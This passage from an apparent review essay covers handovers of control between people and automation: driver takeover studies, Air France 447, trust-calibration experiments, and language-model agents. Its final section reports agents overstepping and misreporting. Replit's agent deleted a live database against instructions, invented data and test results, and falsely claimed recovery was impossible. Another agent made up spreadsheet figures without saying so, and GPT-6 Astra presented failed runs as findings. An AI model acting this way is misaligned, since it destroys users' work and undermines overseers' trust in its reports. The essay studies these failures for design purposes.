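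The drivers' eye movements show that they scanned the mirrors and road, then fixed their gaze ahead. Their early steering was poor because they often chose a lane and began to steer before they had finished scanning. Experienced drivers regained awareness of the road faster than novices, and everyone took longer at higher speeds. Drivers spent less time scanning when they had a shorter time budget, which may only mean that they acted on less information, although a study of takeover time would count it as an improvement.

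The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in Britain in driving simulators while they read, did puzzles, played Tetris, watched videos, drank, or pretended to eat popcorn. People with phones tended to take over quickly but often continued the phone task as they started to drive. Magazine readers put the magazine down and took over at more consistent speeds. After the request to take over, participants looked mostly at the road and speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors.

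Participants took slightly longer to take over for roadworks than when congestion was clearing. The difference was under half a second, but a car at motorway speed covers about 15 metres in half a second. Some participants took longer than 10 seconds, the limit for the first lane-keeping systems approved for use without constant supervision. They didn't know about the limit and had been told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, so we can't tell from the study how many could have met it.

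In studies that Liang and colleagues review, drivers put their hands on the wheel in about the same time in most scenarios, probably because that movement is close to a reflex. Understanding the scene draws on a wider range of abilities. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of avoiding a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A sensor that detects hands on the steering wheel therefore can't confirm that the driver is ready to take over.

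### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying through cloud at night. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

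| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds, and one copilot says "I have the controls" |
| First 20 s | He makes large steering inputs and raises the nose to 11 degrees, so the plane climbs |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot takes control, and the first almost immediately takes it back |
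| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, so the pilot has to lower the nose. The crew never identified the stall, and the copilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up.

The crew noticed the handover at once but not the reason for it, because the disconnection alarm was far more conspicuous than the false speeds. About ten seconds later they called out the loss of speed information, but they never connected it with the procedure for unreliable speeds. The aircraft's message screen didn't show that the speeds disagreed. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and guidance bars on the displays disappeared and came back, at times indicating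 that the pilot should raise the nose.

Later, even the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, made the measurements valid and set off the warning again. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

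The autopilot followed rules written by engineers, not a learned policy, so the case can't show how often a trained neural network would fail. It does show a weakness in any gate that hands over control when the machine's inputs become unreliable, because the person may depend on the same inputs. The pilots needed the speed readings that the autopilot had lost. The failure had also switched off the aircraft's stall protection and changed how it responded to the controls, so the aircraft they took over behaved differently from what they were used to.

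The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. A system that held a safe nose angle and engine power for that long might have let the crew take over with working instruments. This is an inference, not a BEA finding. Such a system could also fail to keep the plane steady in turbulence without reliable speeds.

The investigators did not see this as simply the error of one unusually poor crew, because other crews who lost their speed readings at cruising altitude had also failed to use the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard stall warnings had thought them irrelevant. The two copilots had never trained in flight for manual handling at high altitude or for unreliable speed readings there. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter and solely culpable. A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 because it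 found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

### Losing track of who is steering

Mode confusion occurs when someone is wrong about what the automation is doing. It is most dangerous when neither the person nor the automation is steering. For example, a car's lane-keeping system may switch off because the road markings have worn away, while the driver misses the chime and keeps their hands in their lap. In the opposite error, both steer at once and counteract each other's corrections.

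The two Air France copilots had this problem. When the second copilot took control, the first took it back without announcing it, and the flight recorder shows that both later moved their control sticks at the same time. On this aircraft, neither pilot can easily see what the other is doing with the stick. A person sharing control with software has even fewer clues, because there are no hand movements to watch.

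Automation can also change behaviour without any handover. For example, an autopilot that has been climbing switches to another mode as it levels off at the chosen altitude. Airlines work hard to teach pilots these sequences, but pilots don't always follow them, according to the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2024).

Confusion is less likely when one party announces the transfer, the other confirms it, and control moves only after both have done so. In the British simulator study, drivers at one site gained control by moving the wheel or pedals, while drivers at the other had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. Drivers at the first site generally took longer to reach the target speed, but the simulators also differed, so this doesn't show which method is safer. Zhou and colleagues' robot arm needs no announcement because it follows a simple rule that whoever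 pushes the stick has control.

Rapid switching makes it harder to keep track of who is in control and prevents the person from settling into the task. If steering takes about 6 seconds to settle, as it did for Zhang and Wang's drivers, a driver who gets control for 8 seconds drives steadily for only 2 of them. If the driver has control for 60 seconds, the share of time spent driving steadily rises from 25% to 90%. A value gate such as McMahan and colleagues' can switch much faster because the pilot never stops steering.

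A minimum time between switches would prevent these short turns. It does no harm when the gate is alternating between two nearly equal choices, but it can leave the wrong party in control during an emergency. A sensible version would apply only to switches started by the gate and let the person take over at any time. The argument for a minimum is based on measured recovery times and on switching penalties in formal models, not on experiments comparing different minimum turn lengths with real drivers.

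### How much warning helps

Earlier warnings have the most evidence behind them. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget exceeded it by an average of 6 seconds. Most of the recommended budget is therefore for what happens after the driver first touches the controls.

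Warning drivers earlier helps only up to a point. If a warning comes long before any visible problem, drivers may treat it as a false alarm or become less alert. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve and then worsen as warning time grows, but they base this on a qualitative comparison of studies, which gives no exact optimum. They suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, so that a driver holding a phone would be warned earlier than one watching the road.

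Drivers also have to use extra time promptly. In *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, drivers who succeeded had usually begun the transition within a few seconds, even when they had much longer. Looking at the road and putting a hand on the wheel sooner predicted success with every length of warning. Making slow drivers start sooner might not help them as much, since they may have differed from the faster drivers in other ways.

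An early warning also requires the machine to detect its own limits early. It can do this for a motorway exit on its map, and *When there is no rush to take over* studies requests that arrive in several stages before such exits. Warnings of sudden failures can come much later. In tests of two real cars in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the takeover request came only about half a second before the car left its lane, so even an attentive driver could hardly respond in time.

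### Gradual transfer or a safe stop

Gradual transfer replaces the sudden change with a short period of blending. The policy's weight $\alpha$ might fall steadily from 1 to 0 over 6 seconds. After 2 seconds the driver would have a third of the control, so oversteering then would have a third of its usual effect. This could suit a planned handover, where the policy is still driving well. If the driver is taking over because the policy is heading for an obstacle, the same blend weakens the driver's attempt to avoid it. Evidence on recovery times supports easing drivers in, but it doesn't show that blending is the best way to do it.

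A safe stop doesn't depend on the driver. If the driver is expected to need more time to take over than is available, the system in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* strengthens its warning and starts to brake, steady the car in its lane or avoid the collision by itself. In the example with 6 seconds available and 7 needed, braking early would also give the driver more time. A car can often stop where a handover would fail, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an airliner can't stop in flight. The system also has to recognize the danger and still have enough working sensors and controls to act.

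### Asking a person without handing over

In remote assistance, staff in an operations centre answer a query from the vehicle while its software keeps driving. Their answer is only advice, and the software still determines what the vehicle does, so $\alpha$ stays at 1.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, described this system in a 2024 company statement and calls it fleet response. If a car meets an unclear arrangement of traffic cones, for example, a staff member can look through its cameras and indicate which lanes are closed or suggest a path. The software takes this input into account but remains in control and can reject it. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers over a data link and has to deal with its delays.

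Remote assistance removes the physical part of the takeover, but the person still has to understand an unfamiliar scene from camera images. This is manageable when the car can slow down or wait for an answer, but much harder when it has two seconds to avoid a collision. The car must therefore handle urgent dangers by itself. Waymo's account describes how the system works, but it isn't a controlled comparison of remote assistance with handing over the steering.

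Staff numbers also limit handovers, because a team large enough for scattered requests can be too small when the same problem affects the whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and that the surge of requests caused delays and added to congestion.

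## Why do people hand over control too readily or too rarely?

Even a smooth handover doesn't help if it comes at the wrong time. Many shared-control systems let the person decide when to take over, so the team's results depend on how well that person judges the machine. People can over-rely on the machine by leaving it control or judgment where they would have done better, or under-rely on it by keeping or taking control where it would have done better. Some evidence on these errors comes from people sharing live control, but more comes from people taking advice.

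### Calibrated trust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A person's trust is calibrated when their reliance on the machine matches how reliable it is in each situation. Calibration can't be judged from a raw rate of reliance, such as the share of situations in which the machine steers.

The worked example shows why. The policy does better in the ordinary situations, which make up 80 out of every 100, and the person does better in the ambiguous ones. Three people could each leave the policy in control 80 times and get different results:

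| When the policy steers | Team's success |
|---|---|
| In all 80 ordinary situations | 91% |
| In 80 situations picked at random | 83% |
| In 60 ordinary situations and all 20 ambiguous ones | 81% |

The person in the last row over-relies on the policy in 20 situations and under-relies on it in 20 others. Urging this person to trust the policy either more or less would correct one error and worsen the other.

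To measure calibration, researchers need to know how both parties would have done in each case. In advice studies, they can find this out by recording the person's answer before showing the machine's. Under live control, only one party acts at a time, so researchers usually have to rely on cruder measures.

### Overriding an agent in a missile game

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from falling missiles in a video game. A program aimed the gun, but players could take over the aiming at any moment, and only they could fire. Control of the aim therefore alternated, although the program followed fixed rules with added error rather than a learned policy.

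The experimenters varied the programs' reliability and the predictability of their errors. Reliable programs destroyed about 70% of the missiles when tested alone, and unreliable ones about 30%. When programs with predictable errors missed, they always missed in the same direction, such as too high and to the right, while the others missed in random directions. Players also had one round of sessions without help and another with a perfect program.

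| Program | Missiles destroyed | Time the player spent aiming, per 90-second round | Trust (1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | – |
| Reliable, predictable errors | 82% | 5.3 s | 7.8 |
| Reliable, random errors | 72% | 10.6 s | 6.3 |
| Unreliable, predictable errors | 60% | 24.2 s | 2.2 |
| Unreliable, random errors | 58% | 27.7 s | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 s | 10.6 |

Players relied more on the better programs. Aiming without help took about 25 seconds per round, so players with an unreliable program were doing nearly all the aiming themselves. But they still scored worse than when they played alone, on a measure that combined missiles destroyed with shots wasted. They were right to stop trusting the program, but having to correct it still hurt their performance.

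When a reliable program made predictable errors, players spent half as long correcting it and destroyed 10 percentage points more missiles. Someone who knows that the program always aims too high can plan for it, which is harder when the errors are random. This is good evidence for designing machines that fail in predictable ways, although designers can't choose the errors of a learned policy as easily as those of a program in a game.

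Players also seem to have achieved synergy with the best of the imperfect programs, scoring 82% together, compared with 64% for the players alone and 70% for the program alone. But everyone played without help first, so practice may explain some of the gain, and the program's solo score came from simulations used to tune the game.

Time spent aiming correlated more strongly with players' stated trust (−0.80) than any measure of performance did (0.50 to 0.61), but it doesn't show whether players took over for the right missiles.

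### Switching roles in chess

Hand-and-brain chess splits each move between two partners. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let 21 club players choose their role on every turn. Because both partners contributed to each move, the setup only approximates alternating control.

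The AI partner was Maia, a chess program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. It played at a rating of 1500, the level of an intermediate club player. The participants, whose ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, didn't know Maia's level. They switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves.

In interviews, many players said they chose to be the hand when there were too many options, because the AI's choice of piece narrowed them down. They chose to be the brain when they feared a blunder and wanted to limit what the AI could do. One player changed strategy after a single early move by the AI lost a knight. Two others concluded that the AI was playing badly on purpose. Under time pressure, one player became the hand to avoid having to predict the AI's move, while another became the brain because the AI moved faster.

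Some players also tested the AI. One chose to be the hand when a piece was under attack, to see whether the AI would pick that piece. Counting role choices would classify this as reliance, although the player was trying to find out whether to rely on the AI later.

Moves after a switch were worse, losing an average of 79 hundredths of a pawn by a strong chess program's assessment, compared with 60 when players kept the same role. Switching may have distracted players, or they may have switched because they were already struggling. Positions before a switch didn't clearly differ from others on a measure of how critical they were, but a position can be confusing without being critical. The study also included no solo play for comparison, so it can't show whether the partnership helped.

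A system that could predict when a person was about to switch could offer help at that moment. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict switches from the board position, the game so far, and the player's eye movements. It scored 0.56, where random guessing scores 0.39 and perfect prediction scores 1. At the chosen threshold, it missed 44% of real switches, and about half of the switches it predicted were real, so it is too unreliable to trigger help without many false alarms. Most of the predictive power came from the board position, which scored 0.51 alone, while eye movements and timing scored only 0.42 without it.

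The model predicts players' behavior but doesn't identify the best choice. Moves got worse after switches, so a system that made switching easier might not improve their play.

### Following a robot that guesses

People can rely heavily on a machine that has no skill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in a simulated drone mission where a robot gave advice but controlled nothing. In each trial, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

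The robot said that it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know it was guessing. They also never learned which answers were right.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
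| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy therefore fell by 18 and 24 percentage points in the trials where the robot disagreed. The loss over the whole task was about half as large, because the robot disagreed in half the trials and people hardly ever changed their answer in the others.

Participants would have found it very difficult to tell that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. If a person is right 72% of the time, an equally accurate robot that makes independent errors would agree with them in about 60% of trials. Over 12 trials, that is about seven agreements, compared with six for the faulty robot. The experiments therefore show how much people trust a machine when they can't check its results, not that they ignore evidence of its failures.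 When people do get clear feedback, as in the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, they learn to reject an assistant that is always wrong.

Participants' self-doubt also mattered. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If people sharing control behave the same way, they will tend to leave the machine in control in ambiguous situations, where the policy in the worked example most needs human input.

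Making the robot less humanlike hardly helped. People reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. Holbrook and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, making people think before they see the machine's answer or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals, but they didn't test it in their own task. Cognitive forcing also takes time, which a driver facing an obstacle doesn't have.

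### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much a machine's answer adds to what they already know. Suppose a doctor sees a shadow on a scan that puts the odds of a disease at 3 to 1, and a blood test then lowers them by a factor of five, to 3 to 5. The disease is now less likely than not. An AI then reports odds of 3 to 1 based on the same shadow. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, which raises the odds to 9 to 5 and reverses the diagnosis.

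Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a news article from MIT, describes research on this error. The paper behind it is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It adds a measure of trust and an analysis of real decisions to the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, which described the same double-counting. The new model also concerns advice. A person who doesn't notice any overlap judges a yes-or-no question by the sum

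$$\ell = \ell_{\text{person}} + w\,\ell_{\text{AI}} ,$$

where each $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds that one party's evidence supports. The weight $w$ is the person's trust, with 1 for full trust and less than 1 for under-trust. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each party also has a capability $k$, which measures how informative its evidence is (a capability of 1 gives 76% accuracy alone). The AI's advice makes the person less accurate if

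$$\frac{k_{\text{AI}}}{k_{\text{person}}} < \frac{w+2\lambda-2}{w} .$$

With full trust and 90% overlap, the right-hand side is 0.8, so an AI with less than 80% of the person's capability does harm. Kong and colleagues recommend withholding its advice in that case. Under a second formula, an AI with more than 1.07 times the person's capability does better alone.

Under-trust can protect people who double-count. If $w$ falls to 0.5, advice starts to help once the AI has 60% of the person's capability instead of 80%. But people who under-trust a strong AI also waste more of its information, so the best level of trust depends on how strong the AI is and on the overlap.

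The harm from double-counting is small in this model unless people trust the AI too much. For a person who is right 76% of the time, with full trust and 90% overlap, the formulas give a maximum loss of about 0.9 percentage points. Double-counting is a result of the theory, although Zewe presents it as a key finding, and the paper's data show a different problem.

The data come from an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw a response from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Kong and colleagues estimate that only 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what the workers knew. They also reject the idea that workers ignored the overlap. They estimate a trust weight of 0.285, meaning that workers gave the AI's advice just over a quarter of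 the weight it warranted. At that level of trust, double-counting could make the advice harmful only if the overlap exceeded 86%.

When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time, which was too rarely given how good its advice was. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, people followed a robot at a similar rate, in 58% to 67% of disagreements, but this was too often because the robot's advice was random.

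To test the effect of better calibration, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's. It used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's measured accuracy on each question:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Change with the simulated rule | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

Calibration recovered most of the shortfall with GPT-4o but produced no synergy. With Llama, the workers did better than the rule, probably because they could read the model's reasoning and sometimes spot a mistake. The rule also had an advantage because users rarely know how accurate an AI is on a particular question.

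As another remedy, Kong and colleagues suggest training the AI to supply what the person is missing. In their model, less overlap always makes the team more accurate if the AI's capability stays the same. They haven't trained such an AI, and with overlap already as low as 7%, reducing it further would help little.

The evidence for double-counting is stronger among medical professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but they also treated them as independent of their own information, which can lead people to count the same evidence twice.

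A person supervising a robot could make a similar mistake. If the robot moves towards a decoy that also looks right to the person on the webcam, they may take the robot's choice as confirmation and leave it in control. No experiment has measured how often this happens under alternating control.

### Keeping control at a cost

Some people keep control even when they can see that the machine does better. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people did an assistive task with a robot that gave them different amounts of help. They tended to prefer steering it themselves, although this was worse on every objective measure. They also judged the machine more harshly than themselves. Of the 19 people who failed at least once while steering, only two commented on their own performance.

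More help can weaken people's sense that they are causing the robot's movements. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 24 people who guided a robot arm while a machine blended its commands with theirs. As the machine's share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less in control.

Participants then got a dial that set the machine's share anywhere from 0 to 1. They chose about 0.5 in 54% of trials, full automation in about 20%, and no help in about 5%. So most people did not insist on doing everything themselves. However, the dial started at 0.5 and participants left it there in two-thirds of trials, so the results may partly reflect the starting point. Letting people set the machine's share also doesn't ensure that they get the right amount of help at the right moment.

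Collier and colleagues also describe earlier studies with a clearer downside. In one, users who could customize how the system combined commands chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it. In another, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot for three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but those who controlled the robot manually were more satisfied on average.

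People value influence over a machine even when they don't steer it. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played *Overcooked* with an AI partner. Sometimes they could tell the partner which jobs to favour or avoid. They rated this partner as more effective and enjoyable than one with fixed settings, even after the analysis accounted for the score, and usually chose it for the final round. On three of the five kitchen layouts, players favoured settings that made the partner specialize in one job, although other settings scored as well or better. Players earned a bonus for every dish, so this preference could cost them money.

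*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) similarly found that people's preferences among AI partners did not match how well the partners actually performed, and that they favoured partners that left them something meaningful to contribute.

Alternating control may suit such people better than blending. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two for driving a telepresence robot, which lets a remote user move around a building. Performance was similar, but people who preferred alternating control often said it made them feel more in control.

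We can't judge whether these choices are mistakes by calibrated trust alone. Some people keep control because they wrongly believe they steer better than the machine, and they need better information. Others know the machine is better but still want to steer, and more information about its reliability won't change that trade-off. The trade-off may be reasonable when someone is feeding themselves with a robot arm, but less so when their driving puts other people at risk.

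### Losing skill and losing interest

Reliance also changes what a person can do later. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues found that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, doctors detected growths less often in examinations done without it. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. In addition, the AI only highlighted suspicious areas, and the doctors controlled the instrument throughout.

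If a similar loss of skill occurred under alternating control, it would reduce the value of every takeover. In the worked example, if lack of practice lowers the person's success in ambiguous situations from 75% to 60%, the imperfect gate's gain over the policy alone falls from 4.4 percentage points to 2. The gain disappears if success falls to 47.5%. A person can recover situation awareness lost during a single run by looking around, but that would not restore lost skill. Regular turns at the controls might preserve the person's skill, but would reduce performance somewhat in the short term.

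People may also stop paying attention to a machine that offers help they don't need. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, built a planning model that sometimes withholds advice for this reason. The simulated person follows advice with probability $\theta$, which represents their engagement. If the person would have been right without the advice, $\theta$ falls by 30%. If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one, $\theta$ rises by 30% of its distance from 1.

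In the main scenario, the simulated person is always right in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, while the AI is always right. If a fully engaged person gets five redundant pieces of advice in a row, their engagement falls to 0.17, and they would get the next unfamiliar case right only about 42% of the time, even though the AI's advice is correct. The planner avoids this by giving no advice in familiar situations. It can't observe engagement directly, so it infers engagement from the person's results.

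| | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, with a change every 20 steps | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| Same settings, with changes at random | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |

Withholding advice helped by 6 percentage points in the illustrative scenario, but by only 3 when familiar and unfamiliar situations alternated at random. The benefit disappeared when the simulated person was right no more than 80% of the time in familiar situations, because constant advice was then the best plan. The model also assumes that advice is never wrong and that people can tell what they would have done without it. Its results are a reason to try withholding advice, but Steyvers and Mayer have not tested whether real users would stay more engaged.

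Good advice can also do harm if people follow only part of it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a simple example. A user who goes left earns 0.5 and stops. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at first and would choose at random at the second step. The assistant recommends going right both times, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability $p$. The average reward is

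$$\frac{1-p}{2}+p^2 .$$

If $p$ is 0.3, this comes to 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 the user would earn without help. The suggestions improve the result only if the user accepts more than half of them. Dieckow and Murena propose estimating how often the user accepts advice and what they do when they don't, then suggesting actions that suit that user. In small simulated mazes, this worked better than always suggesting the ideal move, especially for users who seldom followed suggestions. When acceptance declined with each suggestion, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments.

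The example about advice also applies to takeovers. A policy may start an overtaking manoeuvre that it can finish safely, but an anxious driver may take control halfway through. The result can be worse than if either had driven the whole way. A policy that shares control with someone who often intervenes should therefore prefer manoeuvres that the person could also complete.

### Letting the machine keep the easy cases

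Another remedy is to reduce the number of decisions that depend on trust. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, not because they doubted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement in the paper's analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

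This is stronger evidence than a theoretical model provides, because the method accurately predicted how well people would do under arrangements not used to build it. But the arrangement is an uncertainty gate, which passes a case to the person only when the AI is uncertain, so it fails when deceptive cues make the AI confidently wrong. The person then never gets the case, however well calibrated their trust is.

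## Does this hold for language-model agents that work alongside people?

A language-model agent carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a spreadsheet. As with a robot arm, a person can benefit from taking turns with the agent only if the two fail in different situations and the gate can distinguish those situations. But turns are much longer than with a robot arm, the person has to read what the agent has done in order to take over, and the agent itself often decides when to involve the person. Most of the evidence below from studies with people covers cases where the person and the agent both act on the task, rather than cases where the person takes advice. The evidence on when to take back control comes from logs and a simulation.

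### Turns that last minutes or hours

OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. In ordinary use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a post on the website Ftrain. The median turn is much shorter, partly because Claude pauses to ask for feedback and users interrupt it.

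Unlike a driver, a developer who takes over from an agent rarely has to act within seconds, because the codebase doesn't change while they read it. Developers can also undo many changes. The effort of taking over goes into working out what the agent changed, why, and which of its claims are true.

An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone reads about it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier made up data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

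The agent's record may not help the person catch up. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 people and four agent systems doing the same 16 work tasks. One task involved copying figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the bills made up plausible numbers and didn't mention this in its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to summarize the recordings as lists of steps, but for runs like this the summary often just restated the user's instruction. Someone who took over from such a summary would have no warning that the numbers were false.

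Agents also wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos. People mostly used visual tools, which let them see each change as they made it. A person who takes over from an agent may therefore find an unfamiliar script instead of the half-finished slide they expected.

### When the agent decides who moves

*Who Takes the Lead?* tests how well a model works as the gate. A model and a person each control one piece in a small maze, and the team succeeds when either piece reaches the exit. Only one piece can move per turn. The model chooses whether to move its own piece or hand the move to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The person can ignore the recommendation.

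The model receives the whole map, while the person sees only the area around their own piece. In some mazes the model's piece starts two steps nearer the exit, in some the person's does, and in others both start equally far from it. The shorter route always takes five moves, and the team has ten turns. The prompt doesn't state who is nearer, so the model must work it out from the map.

Four of the paper's authors played 120 episodes each, 480 in total, with four models. Each model also solved 50 mazes alone. The last three columns show how often it handed the first move to the person:

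| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model's piece nearer | Level | Person's piece nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person mainly when that shortened the route. Command R showed no such pattern, but it handed over 42.5% of first moves, averaged over the three kinds of maze, compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Counting handovers alone would therefore make the weaker model look like the better collaborator.

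Good choices saved turns. In mazes where the person's piece was nearer the exit, the model's own piece needed at least seven moves, but teams with Qwen averaged 5.2 turns and teams with GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 5.5. Teams with Command A+ failed to finish one episode in eight and averaged 6.8 turns, counting unfinished episodes as ten. Teams with Command R finished only 45% of these mazes. Fewer than half of the directions Command R proposed led towards the exit, so a person who trusted its recommendations would often have gone the wrong way.

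No model gave up the first move without recommending a direction. That was sensible here because the model had the map and the person didn't, so the person's only advantage was the position of a piece. The experiment shows that capable models can use a partner's advantage when they can calculate it, but it doesn't test whether they recognize when a person has better knowledge or judgment.

Four models are too few to show that ability causes selectivity, and they differed in other ways. Command R, for instance, ran without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen used. There were few human partners, and they knew the study's purpose. The prompt described the partner as a "teammate" without mentioning that it was a person. Asking for a move used only a turn, whereas interrupting someone at work takes their attention. The study had no human-only arm, so it can't establish synergy.

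### Agents as judges of their own work

In real work, no map shows whether the agent or the person is nearer the goal, so to decide whether to call a person, the agent has to judge whether its own work is good enough and whether the person's would be better. That judgment may be biased. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and that greater capability could make the bias worse. The article is about models that grade AI output, so the bias may differ when a model compares its work with a person's.

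An agent that also favours its own work over a person's would keep control in many of the cases where the person would do better. In the worked example, the imperfect gate raised the success rate from 84% to 88.4%. Suppose self-preference cuts the gate's correct calls from 80% to 20% of ambiguous situations, and its false alarms from 10% to 2% of ordinary ones. The team's success rate would then be 85.2%, losing nearly three-quarters of the gain. The loss is worse when the person is the better member, because the team can then do much worse than the person would alone.

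People may still be better than language models at much real work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of employees.

Agents can also mistake their own errors for results, in which case they have no reason to ask for help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

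In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

These tests measure whether models prefer their own finished work, which is only indirect evidence of how well they decide halfway through a task whether to ask for help. They might be better at that decision, since the strong models in the maze handed over readily. But a designer who lets the agent alone decide when to hand over is relying on it to judge its own work fairly, and these results give reason to doubt that it will.

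### Using past errors as a warning

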